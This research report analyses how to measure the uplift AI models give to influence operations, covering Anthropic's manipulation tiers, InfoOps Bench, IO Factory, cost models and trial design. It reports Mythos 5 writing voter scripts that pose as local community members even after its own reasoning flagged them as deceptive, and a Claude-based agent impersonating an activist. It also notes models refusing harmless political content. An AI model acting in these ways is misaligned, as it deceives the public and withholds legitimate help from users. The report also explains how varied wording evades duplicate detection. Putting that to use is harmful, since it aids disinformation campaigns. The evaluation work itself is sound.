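Neither the April card nor the September one lists the individual criteria, so readers cannot tell from them whether any concern the variety of the posts. Anthropic gave some idea of what the first version covered when it commented on Mythos Preview's weaknesses in managing personas and networks, coordinating content delivery, and carrying out large-scale social engineering (manipulating people into doing something).

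Variety could help with some of this, especially managing personas. But wording could account for only a small part of the result unless many criteria rewarded it. In the first version, each additional criterion met added 1.4 percentage points, so Mythos Preview's 17.7-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 on voter suppression was equivalent to meeting about 12 more criteria.

The simulated campaigns could provide a direct test of diversity scores. The four models in the revised test ran a total of 192 campaigns across both scenarios and all three levels. Anthropic could calculate self-BLEU or a Vendi score for the posts in each campaign and see whether it predicted the campaign's result. It would have to compare campaigns of the same difficulty, because longer campaigns produce more posts. It would also have to leave out any criterion that directly rewarded variety, since a diversity score would predict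 that criterion almost by definition.

Anthropic has not reported such an analysis in either card. If diversity scores correlated only weakly with results on the full test, they would be a poor substitute for it. A strong correlation would be harder to interpret, because more capable models might be better at both writing varied posts and running campaigns. Comparing repeated attempts by the same model would help show whether the correlation holds when capability is constant.

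### The two tiers of harmful manipulation

Anthropic uses the test to judge whether a model has reached either of two tiers of harmful manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit people's trust by itself, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

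The percentages are less exact than they look, because a step that takes a minute, such as registering an account, might count the same as one that takes a week, such as planning a strategy. Human oversight is also hard to express as a percentage, since a person who spends an hour a week approving posts might catch every serious mistake or none.

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic nevertheless called the result "inconclusive", for two reasons.

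One limitation is that the model scored close to the maximum. With only 2.5 points left in one scenario and 3.5 in the other, the test leaves little room to distinguish a model that barely reaches the threshold from one that far exceeds it. It would also be hard to tell from the test how much better the next model was.

The other limitation is that Claude simulated the target users. Part of the Tier 2 definition depends on effects on people, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts. A simulated user can produce text that expresses trust, but this does not show that a person would have trusted the model.

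Simulated audiences can also differ from real ones in ways that matter for variety. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, ordinary channels resembled each other far more than real channels did. If Claude both writes the posts and plays the readers, it might respond well to arguments that people would find dull or suspicious.

Anthropic's caution about the result is reasonable. Even a very high score cannot establish that the model has reached Tier 2, because the test does not measure everything the definition requires. A very low score would have been good evidence that the model was below Tier 2, provided that it had suitable tools and was trying to succeed. Anthropic is developing a more realistic evaluation and says it is strengthening its safeguards in the meantime.

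The case of the Claude-based agent that impersonated a real activist on Telegram is some evidence, from outside the simulation, that a model can exploit existing trust. The case does not establish Tier 2 capability, because people supervised the agent and nobody measured whether the activist's contacts changed their beliefs.

### How other developers and the EU treat manipulation

Anthropic's tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company complies with rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the EU code, published in July 2025, developers who sign the safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

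The code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Developers must define their own risk tiers, so two companies can both follow the code and measure quite different things.

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, so a model might reach it through private conversations without operating a fake account. A model could reach Anthropic's Tier 1 by automating the work behind a campaign, even if the campaign persuaded nobody.

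OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, included persuasion among four categories of risk that the company tracked before releasing models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It publishes part of that work in reports on covert operations, including the "false front" report of October 2026.

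Investigators can observe real operators and, sometimes, real audiences. But they can start only after somebody has misused a model, and they are unlikely to discover everything the model could have done. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, so it must still assess manipulation under the code even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

None of these policies defines the risk by how varied a model's writing is. Anthropic's tiers come closest to uplift, because they depend on how much of an operator's work a model can take over. Google DeepMind's threshold relates more to the effect on readers.

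### InfoOps Bench and willingness to help

A capable model is less useful to an operator if it refuses. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight providers would write posts promoting claims from real state-backed operations.

Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts claims that could cause harm if people believed them and groups repeated versions of the same claim. A language model rates each claim's potential harm from 1 to 10, and a second model checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark uses only high-harm claims and does not score models on those the second model labelled true.

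By July 2026, the benchmark had drawn on more than 2,100 "operations", each of which is in effect a claim rather than a whole campaign with its own accounts and staff. The researchers add 50 claims a week, so developers cannot prepare a model for a fixed list.

Each model receives every claim in four framings, ranging from a simple request for a post to a request that gives the model a role in which promoting the claim might seem legitimate. All four omit the claim's origin, whether it is true, and the fact that it belongs to an information operation.

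Another language model then judges whether the response amplifies the claim by making it more harmful, preserves it as given, or attenuates it by removing most of the harm. A response complies if it amplifies or preserves the claim. A model's integrity score is the percentage of its responses that do not comply. The judge's compliance labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time.

| Model | Responses that complied |
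|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% |

The judge was a model from Mistral, the French company that also makes Ministral. Mistral's own models did worst, so sharing a developer with the judge does not seem to have helped them. The Ministral models amplified the claims in 62–67% of responses. In one case, Ministral 8B added an accusation about weaponizing deadly pathogens that was not in the original claim.

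A model can avoid complying without refusing. Opus 5 wrote a post in 55.8% of cases, but many of these posts weakened the claim, left it out or disputed it. GPT-5.6 Sol never amplified a claim, and it weakened 35.4% of them. If weakened claims count as help, about 80% of its responses gave the operator something to use. A weakened claim may be useless to an operator trying to cause panic but good enough for one building a persona's history.

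The models complied most often with the plainest request, so an operator may not need an elaborate story to get help, at least when asking for one post at a time.

High integrity also has more than one explanation. Quelle and colleagues ran control tests with harmless political claims and found that many of the safer models avoided political content in general. A model that refuses to write about a new bus line will not spread lies about it, but it also will not help people argue honestly for or against it.

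Another control used well-founded claims critical of China. Except for GLM 5.2, Chinese-developed models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often on these claims than on matched harmless ones. Refusing politically sensitive claims can therefore raise a model's integrity score even when the claims are factual.

### Why willing and capable models can differ

InfoOps Bench and Anthropic's test can give very different impressions of the same model. Opus 5 looks relatively safe in InfoOps Bench, where it complied with 13.2% of the requests. But a helpful-only version scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in Anthropic's test, so the model was able to run a simulated campaign. The Ministral models complied much more often in InfoOps Bench, but this doesn't show that they could run a campaign, because writing a post on request is far easier than managing personas for weeks while platforms ban them.

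Both results matter to an operator. An operator who can remove or get around a model's refusals will care mainly about its ability. But if they use an ordinary commercial service, they also need the model to agree to the task, and may prefer a weaker model that reliably complies.

Anthropic's fully trained models generally declined the simulated campaigns, whose deceptive purpose was obvious. They might still help with parts of such a campaign, because the purpose may not be clear from a request for an innocent-looking post or some voter outreach.

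Anthropic found an example of this in its June 2026 tests of Mythos 5. The model had to write voter outreach scripts that appeared to come from local community members. It wrote in its reasoning that this could be deceptive, but produced the scripts anyway. Anthropic's standard instructions for its models on Claude.ai reduced the problem.

In the later tests, Mythos 5.1 responded suitably in every turn of about 90% of longer conversations on election integrity when it had no such instructions. It responded suitably to 99.67% of single harmful requests. The gap suggests that tests with single requests overstate how well a model would respond to a persistent operator, though the two sets of requests also differed in other ways.

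InfoOps Bench does not measure variety, because it collects only one response for each claim and framing. A model that always produced the same post could receive the same score as one that could restate the claim in 500 convincing ways.

### IO Factory and the effect on a simulated population

InfoOps Bench stops once a model has written a post, whereas *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows posts through a simulated platform and tracks their effect on simulated readers.

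The simulation contains three kinds of AI agent. Civilians are the audience, each with a personality, an account and a place in the network of followers. Campaign agents also have public accounts, and they post, comment and react to promote the campaign's goal. A manager monitors the campaign and gives the campaign agents private guidance, but cannot post. The campaign moves through ten phases, from early research to evaluation.

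For each civilian, the simulation keeps numerical values for attitudes such as trust in a source or support for a policy. A post can change these values only after several things have happened:

1. The platform makes the post visible to a civilian.
2. The civilian encounters it, and the simulation records an exposure.
3. A language model judges how the post bears on the attitude in question.
4. A fixed rule, chosen before the simulation starts, determines whether the value changes and by how much.

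The researchers run the simulation with the campaign agents and then again without them, keeping the other settings the same. They call the difference directional lift:

$$\text{lift} = \Delta_{\text{campaign}} - \Delta_{\text{baseline}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the population's average movement towards the campaign's goal. Suppose a campaign aims to reduce support for the new bus line. Average support falls from 0.50 to 0.44 with the campaign and from 0.50 to 0.48 without it. The lift is 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04, because some of the fall would have happened anyway.

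Olejnik and colleagues ran simulations with up to 100,000 agents and recorded how the agents' simulated attitudes changed. This shows that large simulated campaigns are feasible and that researchers can trace a change in attitude to particular posts. The researchers do not present these changes as an estimate of how many real people a campaign would persuade.

Lift compares a campaign run with the model to no campaign, whereas uplift compares it to a campaign run without the model. If a campaign written by people would also have produced a lift of 0.04, the model's contribution to persuasion would be zero, although it might have saved a lot of work. Estimating the model's contribution would require another simulation in which the campaign agents had only the posts and plans that an operator could produce without the model.

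IO Factory is useful for testing the effect of rewording because it measures exposure separately from persuasion. Researchers could run one campaign with identical posts and another with reworded posts, keeping the arguments, personas and posting times the same. If the simulated platform removed duplicates, the reworded posts would probably reach more civilians, and researchers could use the exposure records to measure the difference.

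The effect on attitudes would be much harder to interpret, because the researchers have to decide in advance how factors such as familiarity, repetition and trust affect the simulated civilians. A rule that made familiar statements more believable would favour the identical posts, while the rewordings might do better if civilians responded to apparent agreement among different people. Either result would mostly reflect the chosen rule, so the simulation could not show whether varied wording persuades real readers.

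## Measuring the advantage an operator gains

Every measurement of uplift needs two results, one with the model and one without it. If a model helps someone produce 800 usable posts in a week, the uplift could be 700 posts or none, depending on how many that person could have produced otherwise.

### Choosing the comparison

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with the model, and the model by itself. The last condition shows whether the people contribute anything. Their main measure is a ratio:

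$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}.$$

The ratio makes results in different units comparable, but it can mislead when the starting point is low. An operator who gets one genuine reply without a model and three with one has a ratio of 3, and so does an operator who goes from 10,000 to 30,000. If the operator got no replies without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. That makes sense for a task like making a virus, where a single success is dangerous, but not for getting a single reply. Studies of influence operations should report the difference as well as the ratio.

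Definitions of uplift also vary. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in people's performance as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for improvements between versions of a model.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, one concerns cyberattacks, and none concerns influence operations. The reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5.

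### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers to the cost argument that he and his co-authors had made in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. The structure is the same, but Musser expresses reviewing speed as a multiple, $\alpha$, of the $L$ posts an hour that a person could write. With an hourly wage of $w$, a generation cost of $IC$ per output and a usable proportion of $p$, each usable post costs

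$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right),$$

compared with $w/L$ for a post that a person writes.

| Quantity | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage ($w$) | $1.41–9.53 | Job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour ($L$) | 5–25 | News reports about Russian operations |
| Speed of reviewing relative to writing ($\alpha$) | 2–10 | Studies of programmers using AI |
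| Cost of one output ($IC$) | $0.0006–0.024 | Prices of commercial models in 2023, with an allowance for operators running their own |

Musser drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. A human-written post cost $0.44 on average. The model became worthwhile once about 25% of its outputs were usable. This threshold fell between 12% and 51% in 95% of the draws, mainly because of uncertainty about $\alpha$.

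If 75% of outputs were usable, a post would cost about $0.13, and a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million (95% range $430,000 to $9.4 million). That is a large campaign, since only three countries exceeded 10 million tweets in the data Twitter published on operations between 2018 and 2021. The saving would still be small for a big state operator. Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence, according to leaked documents cited by Quelle and colleagues.

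The formula covers only the cost of writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content. He treats a model's ability to avoid copied text as an improvement in quality, which the formula does not include.

Less repetition could still save some money by raising $p$. If the usable proportion rose from 75% to 80%, the cost of a post, averaged over Musser's ranges, would fall from 13.4 to 12.6 cents, saving about $84,000 over 10 million posts.

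### What has changed since 2023

Some operators no longer have a person review every post, although Musser assumed that most would. In the Bangladeshi fake news operation that Anthropic described, one person's software generated batches of headlines and stories and scheduled the resulting videos with little supervision. Olejnik likewise had a model, rather than people, rate the persona replies.

Without human review, the proportion of usable posts has much less effect on costs. If generating a post and checking it automatically cost one cent each, a usable post would cost only $0.20 even if nine out of ten posts were rejected. But automatic checks can miss obvious mistakes, such as the error message that a PromptPasta account published.

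Refusals now make a large difference to the usable proportion. If the usable outputs were exactly the compliant responses in InfoOps Bench, a post would cost about $1.12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.11 with Ministral 14B, using Musser's other averages. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance and an operator can rephrase the request. Still, an operator could easily switch to a model that refuses less often. Even Mistral's smallest model in the test, with 3 billion parameters, complied more than 87% of the time.

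Musser anticipated this problem when he considered developers who monitor their models and ban operators. If an unmonitored open model were at least 90% as good as the monitored one, and both produced usable posts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets.

He also thought models might greatly improve the quality of propaganda. So far, the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for savings. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* examined several well-documented operations and found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but the quality of the content remained low.

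### From posts to views

A cheap post is worth little if nobody sees it. The following example uses invented numbers to compare the effects of wording and audience. An operation's authentic views are

$$\text{posts} \times \text{usable share} \times \text{share surviving removal} \times \text{views per surviving post}.$$

| Case | Posts | Usable | Surviving | Views per surviving post | Authentic views |
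|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5 | 1,600 |
| More varied wording | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 5 | 1,760 |
| Established account | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50 | 16,000 |

Rewording that raises survival by 10% adds 160 views, while using an established account adds 14,400. A 10% improvement in any factor would have the same effect, but some factors have much more room to improve. Even if every usable post survived, the total would reach only 4,000 views. Views per post have no such limit, as the Rybar-linked operation's most popular tweet showed.

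Uplift is the difference between these totals and what the same operator would achieve without the model. Suppose the operator could write 500 posts unaided in the time available, all of them usable, with the same survival rate and audience. A new account would get 1,000 views without the model and 1,600 with it, so the model adds 600. An established account would get 10,000 without the model and 16,000 with it, so the model adds 6,000. In both cases, the model multiplies views by 1.6. The model adds more views when the operator already has an audience, but the audience itself counts as uplift only if the model helped to build it.

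Varied wording would matter more if a platform removed posts mainly because they repeated each other. If only 4% of copied posts survived and rewording raised this to 40%, views would rise from 160 to 1,600. It would also matter more if copied posts led to account bans. An operator who had to replace an established account with a new one would go from 50 views per post to 5, so varied wording could protect most of the operation's reach. Varied wording would also matter more if a platform left copied posts up but showed them to fewer people, as Meta's rule on inauthentic sharing allows.

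These calculations count views rather than people. The 1,600 views might come from 1,600 people who each saw one post or 100 people who each saw 16.

### Comparing the candidate measurements

| Measurement | What it captures | Cost | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per usable post | Savings on writing and review | Low: a few days of timed work | Few, if the topic is invented |
| Survival against fixed detectors | Protection from known detection methods | Low, once researchers have a suitable collection of real posts | Detailed results could help operators avoid detection |
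| Number of apparent personas | Ability to pass as many people | Moderate: many readers, or a well-tested classifier | Needs real people's posts for comparison |
| Distinct arguments per batch | Range of content | Low | Few, if the topic is invented |
| Operator hours per week of campaign | Labour saved across all tasks | High | Participants practise running a deceptive campaign |
| Controlled trial with and without the model | The model's effect on any of these outcomes | Highest | As above, plus risks to any readers who take part |

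Cost per usable post is probably the best thing to measure first. Researchers could time people as they write and review posts about an invented bus line. This would replace Musser's borrowed estimate of $\alpha$ with a direct one and show how often people reject posts for being too similar.

A survival test needs posts by people as well as by the model, with the same accounts, links and posting times. Otherwise, a difference in timing could look like a difference in writing. The report should also state how many ordinary accounts the detectors wrongly flag. Using the same detectors each time lets models be compared, but the test will become less realistic as platforms change their methods. Outsiders also cannot include the device and payment data that platforms hold.

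Researchers could count apparent personas by showing readers random pairs of posts and asking whether the same person wrote both. Suppose readers answer yes for a proportion $m$ of the model's pairs. On posts by real people, they answer yes for a proportion $T$ of pairs with one author and $F$ of pairs with different authors. If each apparent person wrote an equal share of the posts, their number is

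$$k = \frac{T-F}{m-F}.$$

For example, if $T$ is 0.80, $F$ is 0.10 and $m$ is 0.17, then $k$ is 10. An operator with 100 personas would in effect have only ten. The estimate is fairly rough. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% range is about 7.5 to 15, even if $T$ and $F$ are known exactly. Readers should also judge pairs from the same persona, because random changes of style would otherwise look like extra people.

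Counting distinct arguments is easier, but it is just as important to compare the model's output with what an operator can do unaided. If there are 12 sensible arguments against a bridge toll and an operator can think of ten in an hour, a model can add at most two. Extra arguments may not help either, since four were no more persuasive than one in the experiment by Ransom and colleagues.

Operator hours cover much more of the work, including translation, programming and account management. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a small-scale example of how to measure them. In a randomised study, five people reproduced the results of 20 research papers, with or without an AI agent. The agent shortened the work and helped people recover when they got stuck, but the researchers could not independently verify that the reproductions were correct. A trial of operators would also need to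 check quality, since a language model that halves the hours may not help much if it also halves the audience.

### Lessons from trials in other fields

The most useful example to follow in designing an operator trial comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either internet access alone or internet access and language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

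Models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but they did not significantly help these novices complete the core tasks. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of those without. The study used mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer uplift from a test of the model alone, such as a diversity score.

The trial also shows why a study should measure more than one outcome. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues later estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points and recording how people use the model. For an influence operation, those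 points might include the first usable post, the first convincing persona and the first genuine reply.

Participants' opinions of whether a model helped were a poor substitute for measured results. Over the weeks, those without models became more convinced that one would have helped, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. The experts' studies had a median of 110 participants. A common problem was that people in the control group could easily use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of 76 people in the control group still reported using it occasionally. Developers can also change a model during a study, so researchers need access to a fixed version.

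Finding participants is difficult too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of how much language models help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams. Researchers studying misuse also have to recruit stand-ins, such as students, whose motives differ from those of real attackers.

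This last problem may be less serious for influence operations, because some real operators are marketing professionals. Anthropic found that the person behind the Kenyan campaign used the same template to promote retail brands. Marketing staff could therefore be realistic participants, though they might not work as hard as real operators to hide the source of a message.

### Designing an operator trial

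An operator trial could take place on a closed social network, with an invented local issue and readers who have agreed to take part. *Sword and Shield* (2025) used a similar setting, in which some participants played "disinformers" on a private forum and everyone had access to a chatbot. Disinformers used the chatbot for advice on avoiding suspicion, while others used it to check claims. A trial that gave the model only to the operator would miss this checking and might overestimate the operator's advantage.

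Researchers would randomly assign participants to run a campaign with or without the model, and assessors would score the results without knowing who had used it. Each participant would need a separate copy of the network, because operators on the same network would compete for the same readers. The sample size would then be the number of networks, not the number of readers. Olejnik and colleagues follow this principle in IO Factory, basing their statistics on 13 matched pairs of simulations rather than on the 10,000 simulated civilians in each.

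The choice of control group depends on the question. A control group without any AI can be used to measure the model's total contribution, but *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that people are increasingly unwilling to work that way. It suggests comparing each model with its predecessor. However, small gains between models can add up to a large one. If each of five models adds 10% to what operators could do with the one before, the total increase is 61%. For a decision about releasing a model, the best comparison may be with the open models that operators can already use.

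Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the usual 0.05 with at least a 95% chance of detecting an important effect, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Suppose a model saves operators five hours a week, and the standard deviation between operators is ten hours. With a 0.05 level and the usual 80% chance of detection, each group needs about 63 people. Raising the chance to 95% increases that to 104, and also lowering the significance level to 0.005 increases it to 159.

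If each of those people needed a network of 40 readers, two groups of 63 would require about 5,000 readers. Simulated readers would be much cheaper but far less informative. A cheaper trial could measure only hours, usable posts and apparent personas, and leave persuasion to separate experiments.

In any version of the trial, researchers should not publish the campaigns on real platforms, and they should tell readers afterwards which accounts were fake and which claims were false. They would also have to withhold details of the methods that worked best, which would make the trial harder for others to check.

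### Diversity scores as a first check

The best argument for diversity scores is that a researcher can calculate one in minutes, without recruiting anyone, and repeat the calculation for every new model. Repeating a trial means finding new participants, so the results may be out of date before anyone can compare the next model.

Researchers can use a score to identify a model that keeps repeating itself even after reasonable efforts to get varied posts. That model would be a poor choice for an operator whose main problem is duplicate matching. Researchers could set the pass mark by measuring how often people's posts on the same subject nearly duplicate each other. Once a model repeats itself no more than people do, a better score is little evidence of greater value to an operator. Many current models might pass, and the check would not help to rank those that do.

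The score would be more informative if it predicted the results of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose running trials on some models, then using regression to estimate uplift for new ones from cheap benchmarks:

$$U \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n.$$

Here each $B$ is a benchmark score and each $\beta$ is its estimated weight. (Their version omits the constant $\beta_0$.) A diversity score could be one of the benchmarks. If its weight were close to zero once the regression included general ability, the diversity score would add nothing useful. Fitting the regression requires trials of many models, since a regression with five benchmarks can fit almost any results from six models perfectly. Researchers would also have to test the regression's predictions on models they had not used to fit it.

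Until such evidence exists, a good score is a reason to run the inexpensive tests of cost, survival and personas, and then a full trial if those tests suggest a substantial advantage. A model with a bad score should still be tested, because operators also use models for translation, programming and planning.
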